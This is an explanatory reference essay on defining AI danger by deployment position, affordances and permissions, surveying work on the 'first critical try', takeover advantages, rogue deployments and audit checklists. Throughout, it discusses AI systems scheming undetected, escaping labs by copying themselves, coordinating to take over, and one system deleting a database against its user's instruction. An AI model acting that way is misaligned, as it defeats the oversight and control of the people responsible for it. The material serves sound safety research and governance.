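# Defining AI danger by deployment, permissions and affordances

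## What it means to define AI danger by position

People who ask whether an AI system is dangerous usually examine the model. They test what it knows, how well it writes software and whether it could help someone build a weapon, and developers run many of these tests before release. Positional accounts of AI danger add the system's *position*, meaning everything outside the model that determines what the system can do: where it runs, the work people give it, the tools and machines it can reach, the actions it may take with them, and the oversight it works under. On these accounts, a model that is safe enough in one position may be very dangerous in another. The danger that matters most here is a failure that nobody could correct afterwards.

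A company can use the same model to answer customers' questions in a chat window and to run jobs on its research cluster, the computers where it trains new models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much two such uses can differ. Customers reach the chat model through an interface that meters and logs their requests. The company has trained this model to refuse harmful requests and added content filters, and the model cannot execute code on the company's servers. A research system built from the same underlying model may read the company's private code, edit experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Staff can rewrite its standing instructions, and they often use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. When the chat model misbehaves, users complain and researchers and journalists write about it, but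 people outside the company may never hear about a fault on the cluster.

Someone might call only the second use dangerous because of what a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, could do from each place. In the chat window it can mislead the reader, perhaps with serious results, but the company can still retrain or withdraw it. On the cluster it might be able to interfere with the retraining. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, or the use of AI systems inside the company, discusses systems that might have permission to read, change and run their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or the mechanisms by which people oversee them. According to the primer, however, there was no public evidence in April 2025 of what companies' internal systems could reach.

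Taken literally, though, "only" is too strong. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues that internal use can endanger the public through sabotage by the AI or misuse by employees, and that tests timed for public release catch neither. It also grants that such tests prevent many harms by outside users, including cybercrime. METR also raises the risk of theft, which the contrast between chat window and cluster leaves out. A company can end the risks of public access by closing the interface, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but somebody may still steal the weights of a model it has trained. So even a model that nobody is running has a position, and that position is more dangerous if the weights are poorly secured.

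### The first critical try

The best-known statement of the idea that one failure might be the last is *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. In item 3, he argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system whose intelligence has reached a "dangerous" level, because an unaligned system at that level would kill everybody on Earth, "and then we don't get to try again". He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and expects that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, researchers would work out which of their ideas were sound. He considers the lack of retries lethal because people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems but cannot learn from an error that has killed them.

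If people keep building ever more dangerous systems, some run of some system will be the first whose failure nobody could recover from. This part of the claim is nearly trivial, since any series has a first member. The claim's importance depends on how much that run differs from the earlier runs, because those are the ones people learned from. How much it differs depends on what makes a try critical.

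If intelligence determines how dangerous an AI is, then every safety lesson comes from weaker systems and has to carry over to a stronger one. Yudkowsky argues that many will not. He thinks some problems first appear at the higher level of intelligence, such as an AI making itself look aligned to deceive its operators.

Suppose instead that an AI's danger depends at least partly on its position. A developer can then run the same weights first where failures are survivable, and what it learns needs to hold only across a change of surroundings. Similarly, a pilot has the same skills in a simulator as in a loaded aircraft, but a crash in the simulator is harmless. This view is more encouraging than the first reading, because a developer can withhold a password more easily than it can precisely control a model's intelligence. But a model that can tell testing from deployment might behave well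 only in testing. A system could also become critical without further training if an engineer gave it a new credential.

Yudkowsky's headline wording favours intelligence. His examples are more mixed:

- a system smart enough to build a "nanosystem" (self-copying molecular machinery) which people have explicitly authorised to build one;
- a system that can design the machinery and is also smart enough to gain unauthorised internet access and pay a human to assemble the ingredients;
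- a system that gets onto the internet without authorisation and builds something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack;
- a system that can treat humans as manipulable machinery and has any two-way causal channel with them, authorised or not;
- a system that can improve itself until it can do what the second or fourth does.

Authorisation, internet access and channels of influence appear throughout the examples, so the claim was partly about position from the start. However, position matters much more in some examples than in others. In the first, people hand over the decisive access. In the second and third, the system obtains it through its own ability. In the fourth, the only access required is a conversation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept the same item and examples in its later edition of the list. Other writers have since defined the critical point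 differently, but anyone who uses the phrase "first critical try" should explain how much of the criticality comes from the machine and how much from what people gave it.

### The terms

Much of the vocabulary for defining AI danger by position comes from Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (November 2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguished the *model* (the weights and their architecture) from the *system*, which also includes the prompts that precede a user's request and any database the model consults. They drew this distinction because a model with no skill at attacking computers may gain some if its prompt contains the manual for an attack tool, so evaluating only the model can miss what the system can do.

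*Capability* is what a system can do when well prompted and well resourced, whether or not its current position allows it. Sharkey and colleagues call this absolute capability and distinguish it from two narrower notions. Contextual capability is what the system could do right now with the resources it has. A trained model in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but has no contextual capabilities. Reachable capability also includes what the system could do with resources it could obtain from its current position. In their example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find a calculator. Reachable capability is the most useful of the three for judging danger, because a list of what a system can access now may understate what it could access later.

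*Propensity* is what a system tends to do in realistic conditions. GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful material, although users who tricked it showed that it could. Sharkey and colleagues point out that propensity is harder to establish than capability, because a single demonstration proves that a system has a capability, while a claim about its tendencies needs a representative sample of the many settings it might encounter.

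Capability and propensity are properties of the system, while the remaining terms describe its position. These terms take their present form from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo. *Deployment context* is the environment a system runs in and its use there. The use matters as well as the environment. A system that transcribes old documents for an army and a system that picks the army's targets share an environment, but only the second does work in which a malfunction could escalate fast. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world available to the system, such as internet access or a code interpreter. A *permission* is an authorisation to take particular actions through its affordances.

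Affordance and permission are easy to confuse, and Stix and colleagues distinguish them using the example of a social media site. A system may be able to reach and read the site but lack permission to post. Or it may have permission to post but no way to reach the site, so it can't use that permission until somebody connects it. The system needs both access and permission to make an authorized post.

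However, it can still post without authority if it has the affordance and only an instruction forbids it. The same report mentions an AI system that deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. The system lacked permission but could delete the database because it had the affordance. Anyone who cites a missing permission as a reason for confidence should therefore be able to say whether the restriction is enforced by a technical block or only by a sentence in a prompt.

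### From training to effects

Sharkey and colleagues arrange these notions in a causal chain, which they trace backwards from the harm an auditor wants to prevent. In forward order, the chain starts with people designing a training run by choosing the data, the algorithms and the amount of computation. Learning turns these into the network's structure, meaning its internal algorithms. That structure gives the system its absolute capabilities and its propensities. The available affordances then determine which of those capabilities it can exercise. Its behaviour is what it actually does, and this affects the world. Other human choices also influence the chain. Deployment design determines who gets access to which functions and when, security guards against theft of the system and against the system gaining access that nobody meant to give it, and the surrounding institutions shape the incentives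 behind the whole process.

If the chat assistant and the research system use identical weights, they first differ in this chain at affordances. If staff use a helpful-only version, the two systems differ earlier, because their propensities differ too. Comparing internal and external use then no longer isolates the effect of position.

The chain also shows that a model's capabilities can grow within a single training run while its access to the world stays the same. A model training on a fixed body of text can only output predictions for the batch in front of it, even if its absolute capabilities are climbing steeply. The jump in what it can do to the world comes later, when somebody connects it to something. Many discussions of AI safety divide a model's life into training and deployment, but Sharkey and colleagues think this division matters for risk only as a rough stand-in for the change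 in affordances. The division can mislead because a model that learns by interacting with real people or live computers has substantial affordances before anyone has "deployed" it.

Their central proposal is therefore that a planned change in affordances should itself be audited, with a risk assessment, scenario planning and fresh evaluations. Such changes include wider distribution, new tools and interfaces, a switch to learning from live interaction, and looser guardrails. A company that wanted to give an already tested model a browser or a code interpreter would have to examine it again. A deployment audit checks whether the company is about to grant too much access on purpose, and a security audit checks whether the system could gain too much access through an accident or a breach. Since wider distribution counts as an affordance, a chat product with a vast public does not automatically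 have modest affordances.

If harm depends on both capability and affordances, an audit triggered only by new training will miss increases in harm that come from new affordances. That reasoning is hard to fault, but the proposal by Sharkey and colleagues, in its general form, has no rule for which changes should trigger an audit. They say openly that they put safety ahead of cost and political viability, and they wrote when giving a model a plugin was still notable. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that companies can fine-tune and connect to other systems continuously, without the natural checkpoints that a product release provides. Requiring a full audit of every new connection would halt such work, while exempting small changes would let a system gain dangerous access gradually.

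### The positional claim

The critical point is the first moment at which a misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe that leaves no chance to correct the mistake. Whether a system has reached that point depends on both its capability and its position. One system can therefore have reached it while another, equally capable system has not, and a change of position alone can bring a system to that point.

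People often use the same words for a weaker, undisputed claim, that context affects risk. A mistranslation, for example, does more damage in a courtroom than in a café. Someone who believes that AI becomes critical at a fixed level of intelligence can agree that context makes accidents more likely or more harmful, and still hold that it doesn't change where that level lies. The difference between the two claims matters when a developer announces that its model scored below the danger threshold in testing. For someone who holds only the weaker claim, that may settle whether the model is critical. Under the positional claim, the announcement is incomplete unless the developer also says where the model will run and what it will be able to reach, and it no longer applies if either changes.

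One can also recommend controls on position without holding the positional claim. Stix and colleagues do so mainly because policymakers can restrict access today, whereas researchers have not agreed on which capabilities, at what level, would let a system escape control. They say a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be ideal if anyone could make one work. They also consider both capability and access in defining the condition they fear, a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems are capable enough to cause loss of control and have, or could get, enough access to do so.

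Capability still matters under the positional claim. *AI Behind Closed Doors* sets aside small, specialised systems because, with few exceptions, they are unlikely to cause severe harm even inside a company. For very capable systems, position may stop making a difference. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system connected to the world only by a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If it is capable enough, it may persuade them to give it internet access. Yudkowsky suspects that an AI much smarter than humans would be dangerous even if it could only produce output that people look at. If he is right, the chat window and the cluster are equally critical positions for such an AI, and the positional claim is true only of less capable systems.

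So the definition by position has a range, and the width of that range and where current systems fall in it are empirical questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) bears on the lower end. METR examined the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed each company's use of AI, including monitoring and safeguards, instead of a single model at release. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to detect it and shut it down. This conclusion applies to particular agents with insiders' access and the abilities of early 2026, and METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

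## Choosing what marks the critical point

How far the agents that METR examined were from the critical point depends on what would have to change for them to reach it. Under one definition, they would have to become more intelligent. Under a second, they would have to gain an option they lack, through either their own progress or somebody's carelessness. Under a third, a particular model would have to end up in a particular position. These definitions agree about many systems, so people switch between them without noticing. But the critical point can fall on different dates depending on which one is used, and they imply different ways of postponing it.

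### A level of intelligence

Under the first definition, a system is critical once its intelligence reaches a dangerous level. This definition comes from the headline wording of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, though his examples also involve access. It lets a developer test a model once, before anyone has decided where it will run, and the result still holds when an engineer adds a tool. It is also cautious, because a company that cannot be sure of keeping a model in a low-risk position should treat it as though it were already in a more dangerous one. And if a system can talk or hack its way into any position it likes, its starting position hardly matters.

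A level of intelligence is dangerous only relative to the world the AI would face. An AI that could overwhelm the computer networks of 2026 might fail against those of a later decade if defenders have had good AI of their own in the meantime. The dangerous level therefore changes over time, and specifying it requires facts about the world outside the model.

### An option to take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, marks the critical point by when AIs have the option to take over, and leaves open how they get it. He says AIs have a decisive strategic advantage if, roughly, they could kill or disempower all humans by trying. The first critical try is the first point, if there ever is one, at which they have that advantage. Until then, people are safe from takeover because no AI could manage one, but afterwards their safety depends on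 the AIs being motivated not to take over.

Carlsmith first sets aside readings of "first critical try" that sound alarming but mean little. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because they couldn't learn from the mistake if it contained deadly poison. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. Engineers have also got hard things right the first time, including the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes settings similar enough to teach them what they needed to know. In his view, a core part of the fear about AI is that no lower-stakes setting will be similar enough. That claim needs its own argument, since one can accept that there will be a first critical try and still expect it to go well.

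He distinguishes four kinds of advantage. An AI agent has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. A set of agents has a *coordination* advantage if they are able to act together and would succeed by doing so. Agents have a *short-term correlation* advantage if separate, problematic attempts by all of them to gain power within a relatively short period would cause nearly all humans to lose power, even without the agents cooperating. They have a *long-term correlation* advantage if the same would happen even with the attempts spread over a relatively long period.

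Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI has a unilateral advantage, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI. This would be hard if one agent could copy or improve itself very fast, or started well ahead of the others. Success could also create the conditions for a coordination advantage. A government may need a superintelligent AI to defend its networks against a superintelligent hacker, and a company may need a second AI to supervise an assistant whose work no human understands. If agents B, C and D are all that stops agent A, the four together may be able to do what none could do alone. They would still need a way to coordinate, and humans might monitor every channel they have. Carlsmith thinks blocking unmonitored channels is a possible defence against AIs somewhat above human level, but he doubts that it would hold against highly superintelligent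 ones.

In any case, it would not help much against correlated escapes. Agent A might copy itself out of a laboratory and onto server farms in one country, and agent B might do the same in another country without knowing about A. Humans may have dealt with A if B escapes six months later, but perhaps not if B escapes the same week. The timing need not be a coincidence, since a war could weaken everybody's defences at once, or one agent's visible attempt could make it worthwhile for others to join in.

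The great strength of this definition is that it picks out what people are afraid of. But it is awkward for anyone who assesses deployments one at a time, because the advantage may belong to a set of deployments, each of which would pass an assessment on its own. It is also hard to apply because, as Carlsmith warns, people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is under way. Someone who has to approve a single deployment also needs to know which of its features would supply the option, and so needs a definition that specifies those features.

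### A model in a position

The notation below is this reference's own. Let O(m, p) be the set of outcomes a model m could bring about from a position p if it tried. The pair (m, p) is *critical* if O(m, p) contains an uncorrectable catastrophe.

"If it tried" keeps motives out of the definition. A well-meaning model forms a critical pair if it could do the damage, just as an honest cashier can be in a position to empty the till. "Could" means with a reasonable chance of success. Whoever uses the definition has to specify how large a chance, because a system "could" carry out a plan that works one time in a million as well as one that works nine times in ten. "From" means that a position is a starting place, so O(m, p) includes what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capability. If m can get itself from p to a more powerful position q, then O(m, p) contains everything in O(m, q), ignoring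 any time lost or suspicion aroused on the way.

If the critical point is defined by a level of intelligence, a pair is critical if and only if m is above that level, whatever p is. Carlsmith's unilateral advantage is much closer to a critical pair, because an AI's options depend on where it is and on the state of the world. But he fixes the outcome as the death or disempowerment of all humans, and an uncorrectable catastrophe might take another form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent endings: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the long-term future. A system that could cause an unrecoverable collapse, but could never rule anybody afterwards, might form a critical pair without having a decisive strategic advantage.

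The notation also has gaps. Covering Carlsmith's coordination and correlation cases would require putting a whole set of pairs inside O, and the set may be critical even when no single pair in it is. O also leaves out what people could do with a model's help. A terrorist using a compliant chatbot is a serious but separate problem.

When a model m is considered together with its position, "m is dangerous" has at least three possible meanings. It may mean that m would be critical in some position, that m is critical in its current position, or that m would be critical in every position where it is useful. A critic who asserts the first and a developer who denies the second could easily argue, but they don't contradict each other.

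The first meaning is too easy to satisfy if it covers every conceivable position. Even a program that can only print "yes" or "no" would count as dangerous, because some government might wire its output to a nuclear arsenal. Anyone who calls a model dangerous in this sense should therefore consider only positions that somebody might realistically grant it or that it might realistically obtain. The third meaning has the worst implications for a developer. If a model is critical in every position where it is useful, the developer cannot rely on its position for safety while using it, and must either trust its motives or leave it idle.

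Take three invented models, A, B and C, in rising order of capability. Take also three positions in rising order of access. In a chat window, the model answers questions. On a reviewed cluster, it writes and runs research code, and staff check its work. On an open cluster, it can also alter its own weights and the software that monitors it. Suppose the pairs come out like this:

| | Chat window | Reviewed cluster | Open cluster |
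|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Not critical | Not critical | Critical |
| Model B | Not critical | Critical | Critical |
| Model C | Critical | Critical | Critical |

Each of the three models would be critical in at least one position, but only C would be critical in every position. Whether A or B is critical now depends on the position its owner has put it in.

Suppose a company finishes training A in January, B in July and C the following January, and deploys each one immediately. If it keeps every model in the chat window, the first critical try comes with C, in the second January. If it puts every model on the reviewed cluster, the first critical try comes with B, in July. If it starts A in the chat window but moves it to the open cluster in March, the first critical try comes in March. The training runs are the same in all three cases, so the gap of up to ten months comes entirely from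 where the company deploys the models.

A definition by level of intelligence would give the same date for all three histories. That is a serious defect if the real table resembles the invented one, but no defect if the real table's columns are identical, as they would be for models that can talk their way out of a chat window. The invented entries can't show which is the case. Real positions will also be harder to put in order, since a company may add monitors at the same time as it adds tools. As the bottom row shows, the company can postpone the date by choosing among these positions only until it runs C, and only if it can keep the earlier models in the positions it chose.

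### Bob becomes dictator

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish Before, when the AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone and cannot resist attempts to change its goals, from After, when it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. So far this resembles Carlsmith's definition. The book's online resources, which MIRI's communications team helped assemble, include a longer treatment, "A Closer Look at Before And After". A commenter copied the relevant text on the forum LessWrong, under the post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

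In that text, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the line slightly differently, between an AI that people can safely test, which does not correctly see itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone, and the AI that matters, which does. Their line depends on what the model believes about its position, which O(m, p) leaves out. A model could have the option and fail to notice it, in which case the pair is critical but the model may go on behaving as it did Before. It could also believe in an option that its testers have faked.

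Giving a model a fake option to take over may show what it would do with a real one, but the test is dangerous if the model already has a real chance of succeeding. A participant in the discussion gives an example with made-up numbers. An AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will make its attempt when the estimate reaches 23 per cent. For 22 days, everything looks fine. A cautious company might trick the AI into thinking its chances are five points better than they are, so that it makes its attempt on day 18. The company would then learn that the AI was willing to attempt a takeover, but it would have run an 18 per cent risk of the attempt succeeding. The participant grants that the plan has many problems. Such tests are safest when the real option is a long way off, which is also when a clever model has the best reason to doubt that the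 option it is offered is real.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the gap with an analogy in which you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. They consider this a poor test because people in the town are watching Bob and can still beat him up and deny him the job, whereas as dictator of the country he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

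When Bob moves from the town hall to the palace, he gains an army but is no more intelligent. In the notation, m stays the same and p changes. Yudkowsky's headline wording was based on intelligence, but he and Soares illustrate the gap here with a case in which intelligence does not change.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a second difficulty. An AI's mind is liable to change as it develops into a superintelligence, and any smarter successors it builds will probably differ from it internally. So AI developers may face two gaps where Bob's fellow citizens face only one. The same mind may behave differently once it has new options, and the mind may also be a new one. A developer who keeps the weights fixed and changes only the AI's position avoids the second gap but still faces the first. Yudkowsky and Soares consider closing the gap by reading the AI's mind or by simulating the moment of opportunity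 in the laboratory. They reply that either method depends on a theory of how the AI thinks, which nobody will have tested in the conditions that matter.

In one reply, a commenter who is probably Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues that there will be many generations of Bobs doing real jobs with real consequences. A later commenter names Barak when answering the same line of argument. The first Bobs do short coding tasks. Later ones do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager with other Bobs on the team, and one may eventually be the actual mayor of a town. Disaster could come without warning only if every one of these Bobs hid his intentions perfectly while still getting other things wrong, which the commenter finds highly unlikely. He does not predict a happy ending, but he expects failures to grow in size along the way, so that if people lose,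 they will have "had many shots and missed them all".

Another participant answers that the last step would still be untested. Developers can catch Bobs scheming, retrain them and improve their monitoring each time, but missing one failure at the final level of capability is enough for a takeover. A real ability to take over is hard to fake, so the final test of the monitoring comes only when an AI has that ability, and nobody can repeat the test after failing it. The retraining may have cured the scheming, or the monitors may have missed a brief moment when an AI decided not to think about takeover until it could win.

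A further comment makes the worry more specific by supposing that all scheming AIs above some capability X can reliably lie in wait without detection, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher capability Y. Researchers could then study only the schemers below X, which are bad at hiding, but would need methods that work all the way up to Y. The commenter calls this case relatively pessimistic but not implausible.

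The answer that the last step remains untested is correct, but it leaves open how likely that step is to fail. As another participant remarks, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But expanding one model's access gradually does not guarantee that the last step is small. One extra credential might turn an attempt that would certainly fail into one that would probably succeed, and a scheming AI may have been waiting for that chance. The many Bobs are therefore a good reason to expect warnings, but a much weaker reason to think that the warnings will show how Bob behaves in the palace.

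In a later reply, a defender of the many-Bobs side objects to treating takeover as a single event. Takeover draws on several abilities, such as hacking and making biological weapons, and models will probably acquire them at different stages, which counts against defining any single dangerous level. Pressed on whether AIs will ever be able to take over, he grants that once society relies on AI models deep in its infrastructure, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage, quite possibly up to extinction, if they all turned malicious at once. Carlsmith would call that a coordination or short-term correlation advantage, depending on how the models came to act together, and much of the advantage would come from where people had deployed them.

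### Whether ability can do without circumstances

Writing m and p as separate terms assumes that we can describe what a model is able to do separately from where it is. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish two kinds of ability claim. "Jian can hit a home run" ascribes a general ability, which they call generic. "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" ascribes a specific one. The first can be true while the second is false, for instance if Jian has left his bat at home. When people say that a model can write malware or pass the bar exam, they normally mean the general kind. O(m, p) is closer to a list of specific abilities, because it covers what a particular model can do in its current situation.

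At first sight, general ability does not depend on circumstances. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get them wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Likewise, a language model's performance on a task can go from failure to success with a different prompt while its competence stays the same.

But anyone testing whether Kevin has the ability must choose the lighting, how long he gets and whether he may pick up the vases. For a language model, the choices include the prompt and the method of sampling its output. Harding and Sharadin suggest that machine-learning practitioners deal with this, in effect, by saying that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. This definition still depends on the conditions but doesn't specify them.

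Harding and Sharadin think this account counts too many things as capabilities. If a user tells a model to answer "57" to every question, and then asks for 23 plus 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That rules out lucky coincidences, but the model still has to try under some conditions. Some abilities may also be specific to a place. Suppose Kevin has memorised every vase in one gallery, which would not help him in any other. Harding and Sharadin allow that we might want to call him able to detect forgeries in that gallery.

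So a claim that a model has a capability need not name particular circumstances, but it does rely on there being some in which the model reliably succeeds. The weakest meaning of "dangerous" has the same form, since it counts a model as dangerous if it would be critical in some position. A laboratory can therefore report a dangerous capability without saying whether its own deployment supplies the conditions that bring it out. If the model fails a capability test, the laboratory has shown only that it failed under the conditions its testers tried.

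Harding and Sharadin regard the choice of what counts as part of the model as largely conventional. They identify a language model with its core function, which takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. They treat the rest as background conditions, including standing instructions, content filters and any outside program that runs the model's code. As a rule of thumb, they count as part of the model whatever evaluators hold fixed across all their tests, and they think very complex additions may amount to a new model.

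Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether a company's model became more dangerous when the company permanently built a code runner into it, because one counts the code runner as part of m and the other as part of p. They should still agree about which deployments are critical, because the combination of m and p is the same however they classify the code runner. I think this is the best reason to apply the word "critical" to pairs. Many risk assessors already work with the combination. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, because they say most risk modelling would do the same. They also describe a method for finding hazards in which assessors examine affordances as well as capabilities.

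### Effective power

In their October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki divide the matter more finely. They write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for delegated authority, k for coordination and coupling with other systems, and η for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. Only c belongs squarely to the model. They treat even autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, since the same model may answer single prompts in one product and run in a loop, with tools and memory, in another.

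The list is useful because different kinds of access have different effects, which an assessor who asked only about internet access would miss. A database can supply facts that were missing from a model's training. An outside service can carry out an operation that the model could otherwise only describe. Authority to act without asking removes a chance for someone to review the action first.

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the formula establishes little. They give no scale for effective power and no form for F. They do not claim that every factor must be present. Nor do they claim that raising a factor must raise the risk, because extra resources may go into monitoring and coordination among systems can strengthen oversight. They also distinguish power from harm. An explanation of a harm must include how the system uses its influence and why the safeguards fail, and for an existential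 harm it must also include why nobody could recover.

The formula does not count against a definition by level of intelligence, because F has no stated form. Perhaps the other factors make no difference once c is high enough, in which case Yudkowsky's headline would be right and the formula would still be true. The fact that most of the letters stand for features of position does not count against the definition either, since the number of letters is no guide to how much each one matters. O(m, p) has the same limitation. It helps people state a claim about a deployment precisely, but nobody can calculate the answer from it. Someone who says that a pair is not critical still has to find out what the position contains and what the model could do with it.

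## Listing what a deployed system can reach and may do

Finding out what a position contains is largely clerical work, and Stix and colleagues recommend an order for it. The assessor starts with the environment and the use, and decides whether together they make a high-stakes context. The assessor then lists the system's affordances, followed by its permissions. For each entry, the assessor works out whether the task requires it and what else it would let the system do, then keeps, narrows or removes it.

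This procedure has no separate step for capability because researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need to cause loss of control. Stix and colleagues compare the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science for governments, with the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Many experts helped to write each document. Both include deception, autonomous replication, AI research and a system's awareness of its own situation. But the report adds persuasion, offensive hacking and several others, and some of the Code's entries, such as seeking power, are behaviours rather than capabilities. Researchers can also agree on a capability but disagree about its parts. For instance, they dispute whether autonomous replication would be dangerous only in a system that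 can copy itself.

Nobody knows how much of a capability is too much, either. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress compared with the past. These thresholds measure different things, and neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control. Two moderate capabilities might also be dangerous together, which thresholds for single capabilities would miss.

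These are good reasons to start with position, since an assessor can find out today whether a system has internet access. But the assessor still has to consider capability. In their checklist, Stix and colleagues ask which undesirable behaviours an affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities". A command line is of little use to a model that can't program. So the disagreement returns as soon as the assessor starts listing affordances, but it is more manageable because it now concerns what one model could do with one tool. An assessor who doesn't know can assume that the model would use the tool as well as a skilled person, though this is cautious only while skilled people are better with the tool than the model is.

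### Deciding whether the stakes are high

Stix and colleagues describe a high-stakes context as one where people can reasonably expect a malfunction to have severe effects. Features of the context, such as great complexity and little time to respond, also make a malfunction more likely to set off a rapid and unavoidable chain of failures. Malfunctions need not be more frequent than elsewhere.

Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The evidence for this list is thin. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Two of the 12 take place in critical infrastructure and two involve the military. AI research was included instead because of the attention that companies and researchers give it and the worry that AI could speed up its own development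 explosively. The three examples are a sensible place to start, but the absence of other systems, such as those hospitals use to order drugs, from 12 hypothetical scenarios is no evidence that they are safe.

The army's targeting system is in a high-stakes context by these criteria, and the system that transcribes its old documents is not. That contrast no longer holds if the targeting software starts to search the transcribed documents, because a misread place name could then end up in a list of targets. Stix and colleagues therefore want assessors to look, in ordinary contexts as well as high-stakes ones, for failures that could spread between connected systems, including systems without AI.

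A high-stakes context also differs from a critical position as defined earlier. Stix and colleagues sort failures by how severe they are and how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" does little damage and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, about $1.4 billion or more, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. In one scenario, 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the EU goes unmet for three months. Stix and colleagues put the cost at $2.26 trillion and still class the failure as bounded. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. A high-stakes context is therefore a reason to examine a deployment closely, but it does not settle whether people could recover from a failure. In a few cases, such as direct control of nuclear weapons,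 Stix and colleagues would reject the deployment whatever its benefits and safeguards.

### An email assistant, entry by entry

In an appendix, Stix and colleagues turn the procedure into a checklist and try it on an AI system that manages an email inbox by summarising and answering messages. They assume the context is not high-stakes, though it would be if a leak could endanger someone's life. The proposed affordances are the infrastructure for sending and receiving mail, read access to a calendar, internet access and access to the user's files. The system would have permission to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments.

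They question two of these entries. The system doesn't need internet access to answer emails, because the user can supply the necessary information. It doesn't need to delete emails either, since archiving them also tidies the inbox and the user can still get them back.

Some other entries are more dangerous than they sound. A system that can reach the user's files and send mail can attach any of those files to an email. To reduce this risk, the user could limit it to a single folder that only the user can add to, approve each message before it goes out, or withdraw file access and attach documents by hand. A system that reads the whole inbox might tell one correspondent what another has written, so the user might show it only the current thread. A calendar that shows only busy and free hours would protect private plans. Because attachments may contain malware, the user could block them or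 allow only small files of less risky types. Most of these limits make the assistant less useful, and the checklist has no formula for deciding when the loss is worth it.

The example also shows that the wording of an entry can mislead. Without "internet access", the assistant can no longer browse, but it can still email anyone. Stix and colleagues deliberately leave out prompt injection, in which attackers hijack the system with instructions hidden in emails. That is a large omission for a system that reads messages from strangers all day. A deployer should go through the list again and consider what a hostile stranger could do with each entry, because a model's good behavior is less reassuring when an attacker may be instructing it.

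An assessor may have to go through the checklist more than once, because one of its questions is whether a particular affordance or permission would itself make the context high-stakes. For example, a summariser for a power company's newsletters may be harmless until somebody connects it to the control room, and the assessor then has to start again.

### Starting from mistakes

Checking every entry this way is slow. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests a way to decide which entries to consider first. The deployer tests the system on situations from its intended job, collects its wrong answers, and works out which affordances and permissions the system would need to act on them. The deployer then restricts those the system would need to act on a wrong answer but not on the right one. This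 applies the security rule of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task needs.

Their example is an assistant at a US intelligence agency. An analyst with a Secret clearance asks it to summarise 11 pages of handwritten notes from a Top Secret briefing. Only some of the lines carry a classification mark. The assistant should propose marks for the unmarked lines, send them to a human for review, and leave those lines out of the summary. It would be wrong to treat all the unmarked lines as Top Secret, treat them all as unclassified, or include them in the summary without marks.

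The inventory for this assistant lists four affordances and ten permissions. The affordances are the notes, the government networks at three levels of classification, the guide to classification, and correctly marked documents for comparison. The permissions include reading documents at every level, proposing marks, editing the notes to attach those marks, saving documents, and summarising both marked and unmarked lines. Pistillo and colleagues would remove the permissions to edit the notes and to summarise unmarked lines. The assistant could still do its job correctly by proposing marks and summarising marked lines.

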